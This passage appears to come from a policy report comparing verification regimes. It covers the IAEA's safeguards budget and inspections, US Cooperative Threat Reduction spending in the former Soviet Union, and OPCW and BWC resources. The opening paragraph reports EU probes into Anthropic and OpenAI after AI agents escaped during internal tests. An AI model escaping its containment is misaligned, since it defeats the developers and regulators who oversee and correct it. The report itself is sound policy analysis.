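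On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company under the AI Act.

The legal outcome is uncertain because the AI agents escaped during internal tests, and the Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission could argue that developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If the Commission opens the cases on this timetable, its existing staff will have to make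 that argument, because the contract agents are not due until 2027.

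## Nuclear safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has 180 member states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) proposes spending €171.4 million from members' compulsory dues on verification in 2026. That is about $188 million at $1.10 to the euro, less than the $235.0 million that Congress gave the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal 2026.

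### From a declaration to a conclusion

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare the design with the building, since an undeclared pipe or door could be used to remove material.

The state then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and reports every change to Vienna. For plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, analysts calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

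MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 1,020 kg left. If it measures only 1,018 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. The difference may come from dust in the pipes or a weighing error, so analysts check whether 2 kg is within the known uncertainty of the measurements. Power reactors are simpler to check because their fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count.

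Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. If the seal on a storage cask is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again, but a broken seal means someone may have opened the cask. Some equipment sends its data to the Agency remotely, which reduces travel.

During an inspection, staff count, weigh and measure a random sample of the items in the accounts. Suppose a store holds 200 containers and the state has emptied ten. An inspector who checks 41 at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. If the state has emptied only one, the chance falls to about 20 per cent. The Agency therefore designs its checks to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect such a loss within one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July.

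Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where a few particles can show whether someone has enriched uranium at the site. Demand for laboratory work is growing. The Agency received about 11 per cent more samples of all kinds in 2022–2023 than in 2020–2021, although the pandemic probably held down the earlier figure.

Finally, analysts combine the accounts and inspection results with satellite images, trade data and other sources to reach a yearly conclusion about each state. The conclusions for 2024, as tabulated by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), differed greatly in strength among the 190 states with safeguards agreements:

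- For 75 states, the Agency reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.
- For 92, it concluded only that the material they had declared stayed in peaceful use.
- For eight, including the five nuclear-armed members of the treaty, its conclusion covered only particular facilities or items.
- For 15, it reached no conclusion, because their agreements contain an outdated exemption for states with very little nuclear material.

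### Where the staff and money go

Salaries and benefits take 74 per cent of the Agency's operating budget, so the cost of each kind of work is a fair guide to the staff it needs. The table shows the proposed operating costs of verification for 2026. The last column is for work the Agency considers necessary but dues do not cover. To fund that work, the Agency must seek extra-budgetary contributions, which are voluntary payments on top of dues, often tied to one purpose.

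| Work | From dues | Left to donors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and evaluation of states | €68.6 million | €1.4 million |
| Seals, cameras and other instruments | €25.0 million | €8.7 million |
| Information technology | €18.2 million | €7.8 million |
| Management and shared services | €18.0 million | €1.6 million |
| Analysis of accounts, satellite images and other information | €14.4 million | €5.2 million |
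| Laboratory analysis of samples | €12.6 million | €3.4 million |
| Planning, methods and training | €9.5 million | €7.0 million |
| Iran's 2015 deal and readiness for North Korea | €3.2 million | €5.0 million |
| Special projects | €1.9 million | None |
| **Total** | **€171.4 million** | **€40.2 million** |

Inspections and state evaluations take 40 per cent of members' dues. Dues cover almost all of the cost of this work, but donors cover 26 per cent of the cost of instruments and 42 per cent of the cost of planning and training. Funding for inspectors' salaries is therefore much more secure than funding for the cameras that record at a site after inspectors leave.

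Replacement equipment has the least secure funding. The Agency wanted €12.1 million for large safeguards investments in 2026. Dues would cover €1.0 million of that, all for a new fuel plant in Japan, and none of the €8.4 million needed by the programme to replace ageing safeguards equipment.

*Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, says that the Agency has some 800 inspectors. That number is more plausible as the staff of the whole safeguards department. If salaries also take 74 per cent of the verification budget, they total about €127 million. Divided among 800 people, that is €159,000 each, a believable average for international staff. If all 800 were inspectors, they would average fewer than 18 days a year in the field.

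### The cost of a site and of a day

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. For days in the field, the latest total is for 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the proposed 2026 budget by these figures gives the following averages:

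| Unit | Dues only (€171.4 million) | With needs left to donors (€211.6 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Per site (÷ 1,300) | €132,000 | €163,000 |
| Per activity (÷ 3,000) | €57,000 | €71,000 |
| Per field day (÷ 14,000) | €12,200 | €15,100 |

The average site gets about 11 days of inspectors' time a year. The figures come from three different years, but this makes little difference because the workload was similar in 2023 and 2024 and the verification budget for 2026 is the same as for 2025. The true averages are slightly lower because the counts of sites, activities and days are all minimums.

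These averages include laboratories, computers and managers, so they overstate the cost of adding one more visit. Dividing only the €68.6 million for inspections and evaluation by the 14,000 days gives €4,900 a day, which still includes desk work in Vienna. A new inspectorate, such as one for data centres, would have to build its own laboratories or their equivalent, so the higher figure is the better guide to its costs.

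Individual sites can also differ greatly from the average. A hospital store with a little uranium may need a short visit every few years, while an enrichment plant needs constant attention. Iran accounts for €10.5 million of the spending on inspections and evaluation, about 29 times the average for the 190 states.

### Zero growth and the surprise in Iraq

In the 1980s the Geneva Group, an alliance of the main Western contributors, began to impose zero real growth across the United Nations system. Each organisation's budget could rise with inflation but not with workload. This policy froze the IAEA's real budget while states built more reactors and brought more material under safeguards.

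The largest failure of those years was in Iraq, which had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. Inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the routine inspections did not cover.

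More staff would probably not have found Iraq's nuclear weapons programme under the old rules. Inspectors could have visited the same agreed points at Tuwaitha twice as often and still reported that the declared material was there. But the rules were only part of the explanation, because safeguards agreements already allowed special inspections elsewhere and the Agency had not used this right to search undeclared sites.

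In 1997 the Agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees its work, approved a model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it declare much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples there. Each state has to accept the protocol separately, so adoption has been slow. By 30 June 2025, it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA (2025).

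The money came later than the new rules. In 2003, members agreed to raise the Agency's budget in real terms from 2004, with much of the increase going to safeguards. This was 12 years after the discoveries in Iraq, but only about a year after Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed and a few months after North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The timing suggests that members agreed to pay for more safeguards because of the crises in Iran and North Korea, since the discoveries in Iraq alone had not persuaded them.

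The workload has kept growing since then. The Agency says it now safeguards a record amount of nuclear material and expects that amount to grow rapidly if governments keep their promises to triple nuclear power capacity. It must also work out how to inspect new kinds of sites, such as small modular reactors and underground stores for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden.

Members have nevertheless become stricter about the Agency's budget. The Agency asked for zero real growth in 2026 and 2027, but members insisted on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros while prices rise. The Agency had calculated a price adjustment of 3.8 per cent a year, partly to correct for earlier inflation. Without it, the verification programme will have about €6.5 million less in 2026 and €13.3 million less in 2027, which is more than members' dues provide each year for inspecting Iran.

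Across the whole Agency, the freeze removes €51.0 million over the two years. Staff found €4.4 million in efficiencies, offsetting about 9 per cent of the loss.

### Iran, from surge to shutdown

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal gave IAEA inspectors extra work, such as monitoring Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. The IAEA estimated that the new work, including work under the protocol, would cost €9.2 million a year.

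The Agency's regular budget had no room for monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In August 2015 the Board authorised the monitoring "subject to the availability of funds", which in practice meant voluntary contributions. The Agency began monitoring when the deal took effect on 16 January 2016, so donors must have paid or promised enough within about five months. The Agency also already had inspectors who knew Iran's plants. The general budget increase of 2003, by contrast, came 12 years after the discoveries in Iraq.

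The speed is less impressive because the sum was small, about 5 per cent of today's verification budget. The money was also easy to justify, because donors could see what they were buying, and several of them had negotiated the deal and needed the inspections to make it work. None of this applies to spare parts for cameras or training for accountants in states that have caused no alarm.

Emergency funding for monitoring the Iran nuclear deal did not become permanent. The 2026 budget still sets aside €7.0 million for this work, of which donors would provide €4.6 million, about two-thirds, and dues €2.3 million. Ordinary safeguards in Iran would take another €10.5 million, bringing the total to €17.4 million.

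The Agency lost its access long before that budget year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) also found that Iran had never credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three places, which the Agency linked to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The *U.S. Statement* (2025), delivered to the Board that September, adds that Iran had since withheld required design information and access.

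Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA 2026). On 9 September in Cairo, its director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return. In November Grossi told the Board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites but still had no access to the bombed ones (IAEA 2025).

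This partial return ended when war broke out again. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a think tank that follows nuclear programmes, reports that the Agency stopped verification in Iran after 28 February 2026. The Korea Times wrote in September that inspections were continuing at the Bushehr power plant. The Agency may have regained access there over the summer, or the article may have been out of date.

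Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. Analysts saw vehicles moving around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but could not confirm the purpose of activity at the enrichment sites without visiting them, according to Newsday. In June 2026 the Agency told members in a confidential report that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). By then inspectors had been unable to check the stockpile for about a year, although the goal is to check the most dangerous material every month.

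Losing access to Iran's sites probably saved the Agency little money. It cannot dismiss its Iran specialists each time inspections stop, because it would need them at once if Iran reopened the sites. The Agency also pays to stay ready to return to North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. The proposed budget for 2026 includes €0.9 million from dues and €0.3 million from donors for this purpose.

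### Late dues and a few large payers

By May 2026 members owed the Agency €124.2 million in regular contributions, according to an EU statement that called the increase in arrears unprecedented. This was 28 per cent of the dues for 2025 and enough to pay all Agency staff for more than four months. Grossi warned in June that the Agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

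The United States and China together owe about €198 million in dues for 2026, 45 per cent of the total, and both have increasingly paid late. Members can lose their vote only once they are more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can pay many months late every year without penalty. Late payment affects the Agency much as a continuing resolution affects an American office, because managers cannot safely hire or sign contracts when the money may not arrive in time.

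The Agency has run short of cash before, in 2023. After an appeal, members paid enough to keep its finances sound throughout 2024, but the relief lasted little more than a year. The Agency is preparing to propose a larger cash reserve, which would help it through a late payment but not if a contributor decided to stop paying.

That risk grew in October 2026. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) reported that the United States was limiting money for two such agencies, even though the State Department had said both directly advance American security. A month later, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the chemical weapons inspectorate was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues.

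Voluntary contributions spread the burden only a little, because they come from governments that already pay dues. Some arrive as equipment or experts' time. Australia, for example, has run a technical support programme for safeguards for 45 years. The IAEA relies on voluntary contributions far more for its nuclear security work, which helps states protect material from theft and sabotage. In the proposed 2026 budget, dues would cover €7.3 million of that work and donors would have to supply €43.0 million, or 85 per cent. Donors can decide each year whether to give again, which makes it difficult to offer permanent posts.

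### Money or access

The case that safeguards are underfunded rests on three facts: the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high, inflation is reducing the budget's value, and 19 per cent of the Agency's operating needs for verification depend on donations. These facts show that the system is under strain, but not that the strain contributed to any of the well-known failures.

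Those failures had more to do with access. Iraq hid its programme in places that routine inspections did not cover. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and Iran restricted them before war forced them to leave. In 2026, the Agency had a budget and trained staff but no access in Iran. The 15 states without a conclusion for 2024 could fix this by updating or cancelling an old protocol, at almost no cost to the Agency.

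However, the record may be biased in favour of this explanation, because failures caused by a lack of money can go unnoticed. A government's expulsion of inspectors is public knowledge. But if a staff shortage led inspectors to miss a small theft from a large plant, the Agency might never find out.

An effect of funding should be easiest to see in states that have already granted wide access. In 2025, 63 states had an Additional Protocol in force but were waiting for the broader conclusion, according to an EU statement (2026). The number was 62 in 2023 and 61 in 2024, while the number with the broader conclusion rose only from 74 to 75. More analysts might resolve some of these cases, but others may depend on answers that only the state can give, or on conditions in the country. Ukraine, for example, cooperates with the Agency, but the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its declared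 material.

Giving inspectors wider access can also make a state cheaper to inspect. Once the Agency has reached the broader conclusion for a state, it can apply "integrated safeguards", which replace some routine inspections with the wider information and short-notice visits that the Additional Protocol allows. By 2024 it was doing this in 71 of the 75 states.

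## Cooperative Threat Reduction in the former Soviet Union

In 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the US Congress was worried about its roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. A coup in Moscow failed in August. In November, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which became law in December, the month the Soviet Union collapsed. The law allowed the Defense Department to use up to $400 million of its fiscal 1992 funds to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy weapons, move and store them safely, and stop them from spreading. This work became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction.

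Nunn warned that the world would soon see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or their greatest proliferation. Congress approved money to address that danger within four months of the coup, but officials took years to spend it.

### From permission to payment

An agency obligates money when it commits itself to pay, for example by signing a contract, and disburses the money when it pays. The table tracks the Defense Department's funds through these stages. The 1994 and 1995 figures come from two GAO audits, *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) and *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The other figures for obligations and payments come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. The last total for authority is the 1995 figure plus later years' funding.

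| Date | Authority to spend | Obligated | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | $400 million | Not given | Under $30 million |
| June 1994 | Over $1 billion | $223 million | $50 million |
| May 1995 | $1.25 billion | $599 million | $177 million |
| Mid-2003 | About $4.5 billion | Over $3.5 billion | Nearly $2.9 billion |

Payments understate the work done because contractors bill after doing it. In March 1995 GAO looked at 18 projects that made up 85 per cent of the budget and found that contractors had done $205.7 million of work, almost twice the recorded payments. But even if doubled, the total payments for May 1995 would be only 28 per cent of the authority Congress had given.

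The programme's payments then rose from about $20 million a year until June 1994 to about $140 million a year over the next 11 months, and to about $335 million a year from then until mid-2003. Congress provided about $400 million a year in that last period, so payments eventually came close to the rate of funding.

### Why spending lagged

Congress first appropriated money directly for the programme in fiscal 1994. For fiscal 1992 and 1993, it gave the Defense Department only transfer authority, which is permission to take money from other defence accounts. Officials had to find accounts that could spare the money. The 1992 authority expired after two years, and they lost $212 million of it at the end of fiscal 1993. The Congressional Research Service puts the authority lost by the end of 1994 at $329 million, more than a quarter of the first $1.2 billion.

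The recipients also had to agree to the help. Each country first signed an "umbrella agreement" covering customs rules and legal protection for American staff. Russia signed in June 1992 and Belarus that October, while Ukraine and Kazakhstan signed in October and December 1993, about two years after the law passed. Each project then needed its own agreement. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign the one on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up $135 million. The Russian parliament delayed a centre to employ former weapons scientists by almost two years.

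Contracting took more time because the Defense Department supplied equipment and services instead of cash. It had to hire American companies, and for several years it did so through its ordinary procedures. It opened a separate programme office in May 1994, and over the following year obligations more than doubled and payments more than tripled. The new office probably helped, but the last two umbrella agreements had come only months earlier, and the Clinton administration was more supportive of the programme than George H. W. Bush's administration, which had thought it premature and did little to choose projects until Congress lost patience.

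Disputes over access and engineering problems caused further delays. Some Russian officials would not open sensitive nuclear sites unless Americans opened theirs. American railcars were hard to adapt to Russian railways, so engineers spent two years developing equipment to improve Russian railcars. The programme also supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, but GAO found that deliveries began only after Russia had finished bringing its tactical, or short-range, warheads home from the other republics. Russia later used the blankets when it withdrew warheads from Ukraine.

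### Funding and stated urgency

The next table shows the Defense Department funding that Congress approved for selected years, alongside the events and warnings of the time. Figures for later years come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

| Fiscal year | Defense Department programme | Events and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $400 million (transfer authority) | The Soviet Union collapses |
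| 1995 | $400 million | The sense of immediate crisis has passed |
| 1996 | $300 million | Other departments get $103 million to continue some projects |
| 2000 | $475.5 million | Russia's 1998 financial crisis has revived fears of theft |
| 2001 | About $440 million | An expert panel proposes $30 billion over ten years |
| 2002 | $403.0 million | The attacks of 11 September |
| 2003 | $416.7 million | The G8 has pledged $20 billion |
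| 2013 | $519.1 million | The umbrella agreement with Russia expires |
| 2015 | $365.1 million | Russia has ended most cooperation |
| 2016 | $358.5 million (authorized) | Most work in Russia is over |

The budget stayed near $400 million for about a decade, regardless of how alarmed officials were. It dropped in 1996 mostly because projects moved to the State and Energy departments. GAO found in 1994 that officials had never estimated what the whole job would cost. They planned to keep asking for $400 million a year because they believed Congress considered that amount acceptable. Assuming inflation of 2.5 per cent a year, the 2003 budget bought about a fifth less than the first one.

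The best-known estimate of the need came from a panel led by Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lloyd Cutler, a former Democratic White House counsel. The Energy Department had commissioned the panel to review its programmes for securing nuclear material and finding civilian work for weapons scientists. *A Report Card on the Department of Energy's Nonproliferation Programs with Russia* (Baker and Cutler, 2001) called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material "the most urgent unmet national security threat to the United States". The panel judged existing efforts "inadequate", according to Bleek's account for the Arms Control Association. It put the need at $30 billion over ten years, or $3 billion a year, about 14 times what the Energy Department's three main programmes in Russia received in fiscal 2001.

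George W. Bush's administration, which took office that month, did not adopt the figure. It requested $138.8 million for the department's main programme to secure nuclear material in fiscal 2002, although the Clinton administration had planned to ask for more than $200 million. After 11 September, Congress gave the programme about $179 million plus $120 million in emergency money, more than twice the request. The attacks had shown that terrorists were willing to kill thousands of people, which made the already known weaknesses at Russian storage sites more alarming.

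In 2002 the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, set up a Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. The United States pledged $10 billion over ten years, and the other members pledged up to $10 billion between them. The American pledge only maintained existing spending of about $1 billion a year, and Russia promised $2 billion of the rest, so the plan offered at most $8 billion in new foreign aid to Russia. Members largely kept their pledges. By 2015, the State Department counted $21 billion in funding since 2002, although some of it went to countries other than Russia.

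President Obama announced an effort in April 2009 to secure vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years. The main Energy Department programme for removing and protecting such material at civilian sites had already grown from $193 million in fiscal 2008 to $405 million in fiscal 2009, a year that was half over when he spoke. Its funding dipped in 2010 and peaked at $503 million in 2012. The speech may have helped sustain the larger budget, but it can hardly explain most of the initial jump. Across all agencies, spending on threat reduction reached about $1.65 billion in fiscal 2013, just over half the annual rate that Baker and Cutler had proposed 12 years earlier.

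The decline began before Russia withdrew. For fiscal 2013 the administration asked for $311 million to secure nuclear sites and detect smuggling, down from $570 million, partly because much of the work was complete. Russian officials did not say until October 2012 that they would let the umbrella agreement lapse. It expired in June 2013, and in late 2014 Russia refused further American help with securing its uranium and plutonium. Exchange Monitor's *New Report Calls for ‘Fully Equal’ Format for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Efforts* describes a 38 per cent fall in American spending on nuclear security worldwide between fiscal 2012 and 2016. Completed upgrades and the end of work in Russia account for much of the fall, but the cuts also slowed or postponed other important projects.

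### Results, and what might have happened anyway

By the end of January 2014 the programme had helped deactivate 7,616 warheads, 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Soviet Union had more than 11,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers when it collapsed. Congress provided about $2.4 billion for this part of the work between fiscal 1993 and 2015, or roughly $960,000 per missile, a figure that also covers the launchers, bombers and submarines.

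"Deactivated" generally means that a warhead has been taken off its missile, not that it has been destroyed. Russia dismantled the warheads itself and wanted no American help. Its officials put the rate at 2,000 to 3,000 a year.

The totals also include weapons that Russia would have scrapped without the programme. In 1995 the Defense Department credited the programme with helping to eliminate about 630 launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. GAO replied that Russia had eliminated more than 400 of them by July 1994, before the first American equipment for this work arrived that September. The equipment could therefore have helped to eliminate at most about 230 of the 630, or 37 per cent. Defence officials told GAO that it might be impossible to determine how many weapons the aid had helped to eliminate.

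By April 1995, Russia had also met its limit on missiles and bombers under START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty. The Clinton administration conceded that Russia could probably comply without help but argued that the aid made the work faster and safer. That is plausible, since Russian officials said they had stopped dismantling some missiles for three months because they didn't have enough capacity to move and dispose of the rocket fuel.

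Ukraine depended more on the aid because it lacked the equipment to take apart its 176 missile silos and their missiles. American cranes, vehicles and fuel helped it remove warheads, and it had returned about 700 of them to Russia by April 1995. Ukrainian officials told the auditors that they could not continue without the programme.

The promise of money may have mattered even more than the equipment. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed in 1992 to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory but then hesitated, partly because of the cost. They recommitted after the Clinton administration offered to help pay. The programme had spent very little by then, as critics point out, but governments can act on a promise before the money arrives. The three countries also had other reasons to disarm, so nobody can say how much the promise influenced their decision.

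The results of the programmes to secure storage sites are harder to count, but the programmes met a need that Russia was doing less to meet itself. GAO reported that by 2007 the Energy Department had helped improve security at 175 of 210 buildings with nuclear material, at a cost of $1.3 billion. The Energy and Defense Departments had finished work at 62 of 97 planned warhead sites, for $920 million. The average was about $7.4 million per building and $14.8 million per warhead site. Both figures are too high, because the totals include unfinished work and, for warheads, safer transport. Two years later the Energy Department had completed its share of the warhead sites, 73 in all.

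### The critics' case

Some members of Congress argued that the programme subsidised Russia's armed forces. Representative Gerald Solomon said that if America paid to scrap old missiles, it was "freeing up other money" for new ones. Supporters replied that Russia received equipment and services it could not divert, and that without this aid Russia would have left its old weapons in place and still bought new ones.

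The supporters' first point does not rebut Solomon's charge, because free equipment still saves a government money if it would otherwise have bought that equipment itself. The charge has some merit for long-range missiles, because Russia was already doing much of the work. It is weaker for chemical weapons, which American officials expected Russia to give a low priority, and for storage sites, where Russia lacked modern systems for tracking its material.

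Critics were also right that the early accounting was poor. By October 1994 the Defense Department had not audited any of the aid, and Congress demanded a report by 5 January 1995. The department issued it on 31 May. That September, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that the report's list of deliveries contained errors and had been almost four months old when issued. Reporting then improved, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997). GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that management and internal controls had become stronger since 2003 but that problems remained.

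Better records could not prevent every bad investment. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to destroy liquid rocket fuel, but the plant sat idle because Russia used the fuel to launch spacecraft during construction. Another programme was meant to find commercial work for weapons scientists. By 1999, nearly half its money had gone to American nuclear laboratories, and Russian institutes had received only about a third after taxes and other charges.

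Storage sites need working cameras, spare parts and trained guards for as long as they hold nuclear material, whereas a missile only has to be destroyed once. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* recommended that the Energy Department estimate what upkeep would cost and whether the Russian sites could pay for it. The department added those estimates and an exit strategy to its plan, and spent heavily on training and repairs. By 2007, however, the two departments still had no agreement on how to visit 44 warhead sites to check on the equipment.

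Cooperation ended before all the upgrades were complete. By then, Russian sites had generally become better at maintaining their systems, according to HSToday's summary of a later audit, though American officials still had concerns. That audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), concluded that outsiders knew little about the sites' current security. American law now generally bars the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding this security work in Russia, including replacing worn-out equipment.

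### How much money the programme could absorb

Until 1994 a larger budget would have done little to speed up the work, because officials could not spend the money they already had. The unspent money did some political damage, because members of Congress saw few results and suspected that the programme was wasting its funds on flights and hotels for American delegations. But the low early spending does not prove that Congress had offered too much, since a much smaller first budget might have made the promises to Ukraine less convincing.

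Limits in the recipient country could hold back one project while others advanced, as happened with chemical weapons destruction in Russia. By May 1995 the programme had paid out only $7.3 million of the $55 million it had committed to Russian chemical disarmament. Russia had taken more than a year to choose a site for a laboratory, and the two governments disagreed about the method of destruction. The Defense Department still requested $104 million for fiscal 1996, although one of its officials expected to obligate only $50 million to $70 million. GAO suggested cutting about $34 million and lists the cut as implemented.

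Legislators who dislike a project can also argue that it cannot absorb more money. For fiscal 2003 the administration wanted $133.6 million for a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye. The House Armed Services Committee said the project could not absorb such a large increase in one year, and Congress allowed $50 million. The House had opposed the plant for years and also doubted Russia's commitment to it, so the size of the increase was probably not its only objection. Congress approved $200.3 million for the plant the following year.

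The limit could rise quickly, as it did for work on warhead storage. For years Russia would not say how many sites needed better security or let Americans visit them. The two governments agreed on some access in February 2003. Two years later Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to speed up the work, and Russia identified the remaining sites. The Energy Department's funding for sites belonging to Russia's missile forces peaked at $152.8 million in fiscal 2007, and the department finished upgrading those sites that October, nearly two years early. American agencies had more than a decade of experience by then, but they could not have used the extra money without access.

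The programme lost some of its first funding because the authority expired before the negotiations ended. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would avoid that problem for part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget by setting no expiry date for it.

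## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each ban a whole class of weapons. Member states of the chemical convention fund an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In a draft budget for 2025, the OPCW (2024) listed 471 fixed-term posts, including 103 for inspection team members. The biological convention has no inspectors. Its Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, began with three posts in 2006, and member states added a fourth from 2023.

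The chemical convention also has a much larger budget than the biological convention. The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, about $91 million at $1.10 to the euro. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the biological convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Even if that budget has since doubled, the chemical convention's is more than 30 times as large.

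### Inspecting weapons sites

States that owned chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them under inspection. Inspectors compared the declared stock with the contents of each storage site and counted munitions as they moved to the destruction plant. They stayed at the plant while it was running so that nobody could secretly divert munitions.

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemicals for use in weapons, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Of the 97 declared production plants, states had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted uses.

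Inspectors still have some weapons work. Japan abandoned chemical weapons in China in the 1940s, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items. Inspectors also check old munitions in countries such as Belgium and France. Weapons inspections made up only 13 per cent of all inspections in 2024, but together with special missions they took 37 per cent of inspectors' days in the field.

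### One chemical plant in 25

The larger task is to check that ordinary chemical plants are not making weapons. The convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. It also covers thousands of other plants that make organic chemicals and might be able to switch to more dangerous ones. The figures below are for 2024.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected | Share | Inspector days per visit |
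|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (few peaceful uses) | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 (some commercial uses) | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 (large-scale industrial uses) | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other organic chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| **All** | **5,072** | **200** | **4%** | **11** |

At this rate the OPCW would need 25 years to visit every site once. It concentrates on the riskier sites, so it would visit each Schedule 2 site about every five or six years. If the plants in the last group were all equally likely to be selected, each would have a 27 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years.

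A state declares its plants each year, and the OPCW chooses which to inspect. It gives the government five days' notice before inspecting a Schedule 3 site or one of the other plants. Managers brief the inspectors and show them round, and the inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration. They can also take samples, but did so in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024.

None of those inspections left the inspectors uncertain about whether a plant was complying. Eleven raised issues that needed more attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to a declaration. Three plants did not qualify for inspection because their governments had declared them by mistake. The inspections therefore mostly improve the declarations. We would expect these results if industry is complying, but also if a government were making weapons at a site it had not declared.

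Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, but no member did so in the convention's first 27 years.

The 2024 budget for chemical weapons verification and inspections was €32.8 million. Dividing it by the 3,530 days that inspectors spent on missions gives about €9,300 a day, or €103,000 for an average industry inspection. A similar calculation for nuclear safeguards gives €12,200 a day, although the two agencies may count days differently.

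### The budget after the last stockpile

The OPCW's budget was about €70 million in 2013, when it had overseen the destruction of about four-fifths of the declared chemicals. By 2024 the OPCW had finished its largest task, overseeing the destruction of the declared stockpiles, and the budget for its regular programmes was €79.7 million. If prices rose by about a quarter over that period, the budget fell by only about 9 per cent in real terms.

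| Year | Verification and inspections | Other programmes | Total | Industry inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €32.8 million | €46.9 million | €79.7 million | 200 |
| 2025 | €33.9 million | €48.2 million | €82.1 million | 200 |
| 2026 | €33.2 million | €47.5 million | €80.7 million | 210 planned |
| 2027 (provisional) | €34.2 million | €47.8 million | €82.0 million | 241 planned |

These are adopted budgets and leave out special funds, such as €1.8 million for security in 2026. Members' dues for 2026 are €80,016,754, the same as in the draft budget for 2025. Members have kept dues flat before. For 2021, the OPCW achieved zero nominal growth partly by moving some of the inspectors' travel costs into a special fund (OPCW, 2020).

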